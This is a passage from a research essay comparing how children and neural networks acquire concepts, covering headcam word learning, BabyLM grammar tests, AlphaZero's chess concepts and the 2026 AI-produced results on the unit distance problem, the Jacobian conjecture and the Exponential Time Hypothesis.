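where $\tau$ is a constant, along with the same expression with frames and utterances exchanged. The loss falls when a frame's vector is closer to the words spoken at that moment than to words spoken at other times. Nobody tells the model which word in an utterance names something in view. It can learn "bucket" only because buckets are in view more often when someone says the word.

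In the test, the model gets one word and must pick the matching picture from four. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | 22 words, frames from Sam's videos | 64 words, single objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Sam's recordings | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| The same, with utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images | 66.7 | 99.4 |

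The near tie with CLIP in the first column is a modest result, because a simple classifier trained on thousands of labelled frames from Sam's videos scored 81.6, well above CLIP. In the second column, where the objects look quite different from anything in Sam's house, CLIP is far ahead. Sam's model got more than half the trials right for only 16 of the 64 words, though some of the others, such as "kayak", had occurred just three times in the training data. Having a concept requires carrying a word's meaning over to new kinds of image, and the model did this, but weakly.

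The 61-hour figure leaves out some help the model received. The camera pointed where Sam's head turned, and Sam's actions and attention influenced what was in view and what adults talked about. The transcripts divided the speech into words, which children have to do themselves, although the transcripts also left out intonation and emphasis. The model was also trained on the same recordings many times.

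A child's surroundings seem to matter a good deal. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, trained separate models on recordings from Sam and two other children and tested them on 41 words. The best models scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. In the recordings behind the lowest score, the parents often discussed things unrelated to what the child was looking at. Training on Sam's full recordings, about three and a half times as much data as the original study used, raised accuracy on the 22 words only to 63.2 per cent. Software transcribed the recordings this time, and it had learned from far more speech than any child hears.

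The repeated passes may matter less. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* describes BabyCL, a 2026 model that learned words from a single pass through a child's recordings in their original order. It could revisit stored earlier material, but it did notably worse than the model that made many passes.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained networks on up to 200 hours of one child's video, without any language. They then added a simple classifier for each of several tasks, such as recognising objects and places. The best networks did about 70 per cent as well as one trained on all of ImageNet, and about as well as one trained on a tenth of it. Dogs, birds, vehicles and clothing formed separate groups in the networks' activity before they were given any labels.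 However, the networks gave too much weight to backgrounds, and a version that completed half-hidden pictures could continue a dog's colour and outline but could not draw plausible legs.

These results suggest that networks can form some useful categories without internet-sized data. Brenden Lake, who worked on all the studies of Sam's recordings except BabyCL, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting". But the results don't show whether children or networks learn more from an hour of experience. Children of 18 to 24 months understand about 300 words on average, far more than anyone has shown Sam's model to have learned, but they have also had about a hundred times as much experience as the model.

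### A child's worth of text

Researchers can give a text-trained network as many words as a child hears, or more. Vong and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million by the age of five, when children process sentences much as adults do. The second estimate is somewhat higher, but both are far below the trillions of words in a large language model's training text.

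The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best model got 81 per cent right after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score nearly 90 per cent, and their pooled judgments score 96 per cent.

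Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who moved the first one would produce "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children learn the right rule although they seldom hear sentences that distinguish it from the wrong one. Models with the GPT-2 design barely beat guessing on questions of this kind, and increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words did not help. A model of this design trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a wider set of constructions that linguists use in arguments about inborn grammar.

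Even these scores depend on a generous way of counting words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rules now allow ten passes over the text, so a model in the larger category can read a billion words in all. Earlier rounds had no limit on passes. The organisers argued that people can also return to remembered sentences, but Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified treating memory as equivalent to repeated training. On the other hand, unlike a model trained on text, a child also sees, touches and takes part in the events that people talk about.

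Bazin and colleagues also find that speech addressed to children has no consistent advantage over Wikipedia as training text, and they take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children. The evidence for that is weak, because BLiMP tests common grammar that occurs in almost any text and so may be a poor way to detect what is distinctive about speech to children. With other tests, *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) found that such speech helped models judge grammar, while Wikipedia helped with meaning.

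Wilcox et al. (2025) emphasise how much the small models learn, and conclude that human-scale text is enough for models to form robust generalisations about language, though not yet by psychologically plausible means. That seems right for common grammar, but good evidence still suggests that networks need more data than people to learn rare constructions.

### A new letter from one example

In 2015, Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum ran what became the classic comparison of people and networks. They showed people one example of an unfamiliar handwritten character and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5 per cent of the time, a standard convolutional network 13.5 per cent, and a program that treats each character as a series of pen strokes 3.3 per cent. The network and the program had both been trained on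 30 other alphabets.

Networks have since caught up at recognition, but they need more training. Meta-learning soon gave about 96 per cent accuracy when the 20 characters came from a mixture of alphabets. Characters from a single alphabet look more alike, and in a 2019 progress report the same three researchers found that one such network still got 13.7 per cent of them wrong. When trained on only five alphabets, it got 30 per cent wrong, compared with 4.2 per cent for the stroke program. Another network had cut errors to 1.5 per cent, fewer than people make, after training on more alphabets and on altered copies of the images. Most of these networks could only recognise characters, whereas people can also copy a new character, divide it into strokes and invent others in the same style.

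Language models also need long preparation before they can learn quickly from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM-sized training sets are too small for this ability to develop reliably. They cite evidence that the necessary circuits appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion words or word fragments, at least fifty times what a five-year-old has heard. GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but this doesn't refute the claim about data, because the ability depends on a vast amount of earlier training.

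### The head start from evolution

Evolution also gave people a kind of earlier training by shaping the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so it may be unfair to compare a child with a network that starts from random weights. On this view, a model's pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together.

The size of the genome limits this argument. The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which can carry two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Ten trillion words of text take up tens of millions of megabytes. The genome is therefore far too small to hold anything like a model's training data, and no gene contains English vocabulary. Evolution could still have given children a better way of learning.

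A small amount of built-in knowledge can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. The stroke program did well with five alphabets because its designers had, in effect, built in the knowledge that people write with pens. It is less clear whether children need similar built-in knowledge about objects. Orhan and Lake suggest that an inborn ability to pick out objects may be unnecessary, since their networks partly learned to do this from video, but they leave open whether such networks could reach human level without it. *Objects Before Words* (2026) added a preference for tracking objects to the design of Sam's model and reported consistent but modest gains on unfamiliar kinds of image.

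Networks that start from random weights need more text than children to learn rare grammar. But if children owe their speed to inherited structure, the difference comes from the starting point, and a network with a better starting point might learn as fast. Bazin and colleagues point out that the BabyLM results neither prove nor refute the case for inborn grammar.

### Odd ones out and typical birds

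A network might learn as quickly as a child and still form different concepts. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the concepts themselves using a task from psychology, in which the model picks the odd one out of three objects, such as a robin, an eagle and a hammer. They collected 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects from each of two models, GPT-3.5, which was given descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision, which was given photographs. Comparable human judgments already existed.

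The analysis gives each object a list of numbers $x$, none of them negative and most near zero, and adjusts the lists to predict the judgments. For objects $i$, $j$ and $k$, the predicted probability that $k$ is the odd one out is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\,x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{\,x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{\,x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{\,x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

If one position in the list is high for the robin and the eagle but zero for the hammer, the hammer becomes more likely to be the odd one out. People can look at which objects score high in that position and give it a name, such as "animal".

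Most of the positions, or dimensions, were easy to name, and included food, vehicles and electronics. Each model had 66 dimensions, and 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at above 0.4. The fact that people also have 66 is not evidence of similarity, because Du and colleagues chose the number to match. The differences were mostly about perception. People had dimensions for red, white and tubular things, while the models had narrower categories such as livestock and frozen treats.

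*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in ratings of about 4,442 words. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reported that GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were, and linked the improvement to GPT-4's training on images.

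*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers took the vectors that more than 40 open models assign to 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and used an algorithm to group similar vectors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups agreed with human categories at about 0.55. The models did much worse on typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, so if a model's vectors reflected typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models of the kind behind chatbots, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.15.

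The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Three objects drawn from a pool of 1,854 usually belong to different categories, so the odd-one-out task mostly tests broad structure, on which Shani and colleagues also found agreement between models and humans. The studies also use different measures, one based on a model's answers and the other on distances between its vectors. Du and colleagues tried both on two open models. Answers matched human similarity judgments much better than distances did for the image-text model Qwen2-VL (0.70 against 0.42), but only slightly better for the text model Llama 3.1 (0.51 against 0.49).

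A model could therefore encode which birds are typical without placing them closest to the word "bird". *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) gives some support for this. It asked models directly how likely a member of a category is to have a given feature, and their ratings correlated with people's at between 0.38 and 0.85. Feature likelihood is not quite the same as typicality, so the best check would be to ask the same models to rate the typicality of the same 1,049 items.

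Shani and colleagues go further and argue that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. Their score penalises categories whose members are widely spread out, and the models' groups score better than the human categories. But the grouping algorithm chooses groups to keep this spread small, and people didn't form their categories that way, so the result is weak evidence of how either people or models think.

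### Unlike ours, or not a concept

A concept has to support inferences, but it need not reflect typicality. A system that treated robins and penguins as equally good birds could still conclude that both lay eggs. Zoologists classify animals this way, and nobody says they lack the concept of a bird. Similarly, the early image networks that relied on texture more than shape had categories unlike ours, but this alone did not show that they had no categories.

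Resemblance to people does not prove that a system has concepts. A table of human ratings would match people perfectly but could not infer anything. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so we would expect human-like dimensions even if networks only absorb existing concepts and never form new ones. People are also an imperfect standard, since they got about a fifth of the answers wrong in Lake and Baroni's artificial language.

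The distinction matters for interpreting the mistakes of Sam's model. It did badly on the word "hand" because adults mostly said it while Sam was playing with sand, so the model linked both "hand" and "sand" to sand. This correctly counts as a failure on a test of the word "hand", but the model had a category that fitted its visual input and had attached an extra name to it.

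## Ideas that people did not supply

The networks that researchers compared with children were learning words that adults already used. According to version 3 of the critics' claim, networks can learn such concepts but never originate one. Testing this requires deciding what counts as a new concept, which is difficult.

### What would count as new

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI researcher who is sceptical of current methods, argues that training gives a language model more and more partial concepts, but that most of them are already in its data and take many examples to learn. People also pick up new analogies quickly, create new concepts and rework old ones. He doubts that more training of the same kind would lead a model to do this, even if the training never stopped. The Othello networks might be an example of a partial concept, since they used the state of the board to predict legal moves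 but did not use it for a new task.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that nearly all children, not only geniuses, have nearly everything that makes people intelligent, and that adults overlook how much children do to build a picture of the world. By this standard, a child who works out that pouring juice into a taller glass does not make more juice has originated something, even if other people already knew it. Benson-Tilsen would therefore be impressed by a model that independently derived a known idea, such as Cantor's diagonal argument, which proves that some infinities are larger than others.

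The usual objection is that people also form new concepts by combining old ones. Negative numbers grew out of subtraction, debt and zero, and nobody could explain a concept that had no connection to any existing one. But if every combination counts as a new concept, the claim is trivially false, because a model combines old concepts whenever it writes a sentence nobody has written before. Negative numbers became a concept in their own right because people could use them in problems that had nothing to do with debt.

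This suggests three working criteria for a new concept. It should be absent from the training data, help with more than one problem, and be something others can learn and use. A small network rediscovered trigonometry in clock arithmetic, and GPT-6 Astra developed a shorthand for unfamiliar games. Both examples partly meet the criteria, but people already knew the trigonometry and had written the games' rules.

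Absence from the training data is the hardest criterion to apply. Benson-Tilsen once suggested removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training text to see whether the model would invent it. He later decided that the experiment was underspecified, because it was unclear whether to also remove the cross product, the way of multiplying vectors that textbooks use to define angular momentum. Physicists had studied angular momentum in detail before anyone wrote down the cross product explicitly. He concluded that most concepts develop over a long period of intellectual history, so there is no clear line between what to remove and what to keep.

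### Chess without human games

A program that learns by playing against itself has no human text in its training data to remove. DeepMind's AlphaZero starts from random weights, is given only the rules of chess, and trains on its own games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate $v$ of the likely result. A search procedure then uses these numbers to explore possible continuations.

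Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined whether such a network arrives at concepts that people use. They took snapshots of the network throughout training and trained linear probes on every layer of each snapshot to predict the value of a human concept from the network's activity. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a chess program that uses human-written formulas to calculate quantities such as king safety and piece mobility.

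Probes could predict many of these concepts well from the trained network. The improvement came quite suddenly, with many concepts becoming readable at around the 32,000th training step. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much the network valued each piece by fitting

$$v \approx \tanh\Big(\sum_p w_p\, d_p\Big)$$

where $d_p$ is one side's advantage in pieces of type $p$ and $w_p$ is the value of that type. During training, the values moved close to those in chess textbooks, where a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

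AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of human chess players. Humans long favoured moving the king's pawn first and gradually took up other first moves, while AlphaZero began by treating nearly all first moves as reasonable and then narrowed its choice.

Probes cannot prove that AlphaZero uses king safety when it chooses a move, and some of the concepts, such as material balance, are easy to calculate from the board. Still, the network formed these concepts without any human games, which counts against the idea that networks can learn concepts only from human data. AlphaZero originated them by Benson-Tilsen's more generous standard. But the researchers looked only for concepts that people had already named, so they could not have found one new to chess.

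### Teaching grandmasters

Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for what the earlier study could not find. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search provides a line of play that it prefers and other lines that it considered and rejected. Let $z^+_t$ be the network's activity after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z^-_t$ its activity at the same point in a rejected one. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector $c$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

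$$c \cdot z^+_t > c \cdot z^-_t \qquad \text{for every } t$$

A vector that meets this condition represents something present throughout the good plan and missing from the bad one. But it may only reflect a quirk of a few positions, so each candidate went through two filters.

To test whether a candidate concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet choose the right moves and trained it on positions where the concept scored highly. They then checked whether it chose better moves in other positions with the same concept, and compared the result with that of training on randomly chosen positions.

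The novelty filter relied on two collections of games, one by people and one by AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues ran both through the network and found the main directions in which its activity varied, $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ for the human games and $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ for AlphaZero's. They then compared how well the first $k$ directions of each kind could rebuild the concept:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{a}\Big|c - \sum_{i \le k} a_i h_i\Big|^2 - \min_{b}\Big|c - \sum_{i \le k} b_i g_i\Big|^2$$

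A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than human games do. This is a reasonable but indirect filter. It shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's play, but some human player may still have had the idea.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts that remained. Each first attempted a set of positions unaided, then saw the moves AlphaZero preferred there, with no explanation in words, and finally attempted new positions based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44.

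All four grandmasters improved, but each test had only about a dozen positions, and the smallest gain was one extra correct answer. No comparison group of grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions, so the players may have improved partly by learning to expect the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. The experiment with student networks included that comparison, so it is better evidence that the concepts themselves can be taught.

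Even so, these concepts come closer to meeting all three criteria than anything from a language model. The training data contained no human ideas beyond the rules, each concept applied to many positions, and both networks and people learned from examples of it. However, the concepts are useful only in chess. The largest gap is that nobody has stated them in words, so it is hard to judge whether they are new concepts or unusual mixtures of familiar ones.

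### The unit distance problem

Mathematicians have to write their ideas down, which makes it easier to tell what is new in them. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of well-known open problems, and experts examined several of the solutions closely.

The first to attract wide attention was a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If one places $n$ points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős showed that a square grid gives slightly more pairs than a fixed multiple of $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

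The grid works because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in many ways. Each grid point has 8 others at distance $\sqrt{5}$, since $5 = 1^2 + 2^2$ and the signs and order can vary. It has 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$, where $65 = 5 \times 13$, and 32 at distance $\sqrt{1105}$, where $1105 = 5 \times 13 \times 17$. Shrinking the grid turns the chosen distance into a unit distance. Each additional prime doubles the number of points at that distance but also requires a larger grid, so the gain is slight.

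In algebra, grid points are numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$. Erdős kept this number system and used more primes. OpenAI's model fixed the primes and used ever more complicated number systems. As the complexity $f$ of the system grows, one ordinary prime splits into more and more factors. The number of available steps then grows exponentially with $f$, and so does the number of points. Suppose there are $A^f$ points and each has about $B^f$ neighbours at distance one, with $B$ greater than 1. The number of pairs is then roughly

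$$A^f B^f = (A^f)^{\,1 + \log B/\log A}$$

and the exponent stays above 1 by the same amount however large $f$ becomes. That amount was tiny at first. In a simplified version of the proof by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the exponent is about $1 + 6 \times 10^{-38}$. Will Sawin has since raised it to about 1.014, according to Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

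Alon and colleagues identify the growing complexity of the number systems as a new ingredient. The tools for controlling such systems are decades old, and others had already used infinite sequences of these systems to design codes and pack spheres. Such sequences are a natural choice for those problems, which are set in high-dimensional space, but a much less natural one for points on a flat plane.

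In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Sawin explains why the step was hard to find. Replacing Erdős's number system with any other single system gives exactly the same result, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. Networks have similar trouble learning a product of several inputs, because a partial solution brings no visible improvement. Jacob Tsimerman writes in the same paper that he had briefly looked for a counterexample. The idea of growing complexity had occurred to him, but he considered it a frightening approach that often fails.

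The contributors disagree about how much originality the counterexample took. Arul Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, thinks it shows that current models can have original and ingenious ideas. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural though highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's. He notes that it provides no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample with about as much effort as they spent reading it, though nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

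Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure such things. Imagine giving an expert hints until the expert can reconstruct the proof. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the remaining work takes time $t$, the difficulty of the proof is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

The term $2^k$ appears because an expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of them. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use number systems of increasing complexity while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated solution of a related problem would need a longer one. He also expects AI to solve many problems soon whose solutions people cannot explain away in this way.

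One would expect a new combination of known ideas to produce a short list of generic hints. Such a list also fits the criteria, which this result only partly meets. The argument can be taught, since it now takes only a few pages, but it is unclear whether it can be used elsewhere. Sawin considered two closely related problems and found serious obstacles in both.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns the same number of outputs, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture says that if two different inputs near each other never give the same output, the map is reversible everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that he credited Akhil Mathew with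 prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

The map sends three different points, $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, to the same point, which anyone can check by hand. Finding the map is harder. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that one would expect to have to satisfy 1,299 equations, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients. He considers it highly unlikely that brute force could have found the map.

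Mathematicians later found an explanation that makes it less surprising. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, but different pairs can give the same cubic. For example, $(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ comes from three pairs, because any of its factors can be the linear one. If the two polynomials in a pair share no root, a small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly, so it stays clear which root belongs to the linear polynomial. Multiplication can therefore be reversed near such a pair, although it cannot be reversed over all pairs at once.

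The conjecture is about ordinary space, however. Pairs of polynomials do not automatically form such a space, but the pairs that satisfy two well-chosen conditions form ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

On this account, the counterexample combines familiar algebra in an unexpected way. But mathematicians worked out this account afterwards, and Tao's post does not describe how Fable found the map. The model may have used the idea about factors, or it may have searched cleverly among candidates without it. Both routes would produce the same formula, so a new object is weaker evidence of a new concept than a new method is.

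### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A refutation from October 2026 does contain a method. The problem called 3-SAT gives a list of conditions, each of which demands that at least one of three variables has a stated value, true or false. One has to decide whether some choice of values for all $n$ variables meets every condition. Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, says that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated algorithm that refutes it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's as

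$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from a much smaller factor. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, as a refutation requires.

Majdoddin (2026) explains how the other algorithm works in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The algorithm turns 3-SAT into a sum over a network in which every node is linked to every other node. Each link carries a string of bits that the nodes at both ends must agree on. The algorithm rewrites these agreement checks as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, chosen so that each term takes little computation when calculated in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure on the merged network.

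Majdoddin also tested whether the scheme is equivalent to an older method. Two established families of methods for such sums are special cases of it. With three nodes, the scheme can do nothing that those families can't, but with four it takes about $N^{3.93}$ steps, where $N$ is the number of possible strings on a link, while every method from either family takes at least $N^4$. The calculation relies on the latest results about fast matrix multiplication. It is good evidence that the scheme adds something, but Majdoddin did the work with Claude models, so the assessment is not entirely independent of the kind of system that produced the idea.

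The scheme is also reusable to some extent. It can count how many choices of values meet exactly $j$ of the conditions, for every $j$, which refutes a second hypothesis about a related problem. But as Fortnow points out, the refutation yields nothing new for other problems such as the Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many variables. The algorithms also have no practical use. Majdoddin's improved estimate is that Anthropic's algorithm for general 3-SAT begins to beat existing methods only when the number of variables has more than two billion digits.

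Teaching the idea to people took a lot of work. Xu Yue (2026), in China Science Daily, reports that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version impossible to read, and that he and others prepared a clearer one before publication. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a simpler refutation that appeared about a month later.

Neither Fortnow nor Majdoddin says outright whether the key step was a new notion. The number theorist James Maynard came closer to doing so for a different result, in which an unreleased version of Claude made progress on how the prime numbers are distributed. He told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. This is the most favourable expert opinion on originality among these cases, but it is one mathematician's first impression.

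### Successes without new ideas

Other records involved no new idea. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how rich its set of fractional solutions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A model can evidently surpass all human results on a problem using an idea that people gave it.

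The models' reliance on old ideas is clearer in messier work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to recognise a better idea when they produced one.

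One explanation for the contrast is that a proof checker or a calculation can reject hundreds of bad mathematical ideas, but no similar test exists for deciding which finding in a report matters most. Anthropic says that a staff member, Jarred Sumner, asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that all 650 ideas it tried failed. After Sumner asked it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found the result on primes that Maynard praised.

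The published successes are also a selection. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI's early October release solved 372 major open problems, less than 10 per cent of those its AI had been given. Wood makes a similar point about the unit distance result, which does not show how often models have claimed proofs that were wrong. One real exception would disprove the claim that networks originate no concepts, even if it came from a selected set. But selected cases cannot show how often networks have original ideas, or how they compare with people, whose failed ideas nobody counts either.

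Hindsight also affects the verdicts, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. The first readers of a proof may instead overrate its novelty because they don't know the literature it draws on. The problem is acute when few people understand the proof. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of its proofs so far. Nobody can say whether a proof contains a new concept until someone has read it well enough to compare it with earlier work. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* for a later AI-assisted proof about quantum computing, relating each of its four main steps to the existing literature.

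However, these models should be compared with what mathematicians normally do. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, suspects that 99 per cent of all theorems use mathematics already known. If he is even roughly right, a failure to introduce new notions might distinguish these models from the few mathematicians who do so, but would not distinguish them from most. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow still believes that settling whether P equals NP, the central open problem of computer science, requires new techniques that AI will not devise on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI models finding proofs within five years.

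### Models that know only the past

A model trained only on text from before a discovery would meet the first criterion by design. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on text only up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Researchers in Zurich have built the Ranke-4B models, which could serve as a starting point. They have 4 billion weights and were trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text, in versions whose text stops at 1913 or at one of several later dates. But they are meant for studying how people of the time wrote and thought, and they are probably too weak for Hassabis's test. The leading models are trained on trillions of tokens, and Allen-Zhu's models could barely combine two facts in a prompt after training on one or two trillion. If a historical model failed to invent relativity,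 it would most likely be because it could not do physics. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model that can.

A success would be hard to interpret too. Some scanned books have the wrong date or an introduction written later, so newer ideas can leak into the training text. An examiner who knows the answer can also give it away in the question, for instance by asking whether gravity might be a property of space. By 1911 the mathematics of curved space was more than fifty years old, and Einstein had already argued that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. A model that put these together would have done something remarkable, but as with angular momentum, critics could still describe the result as a combination of old ideas.
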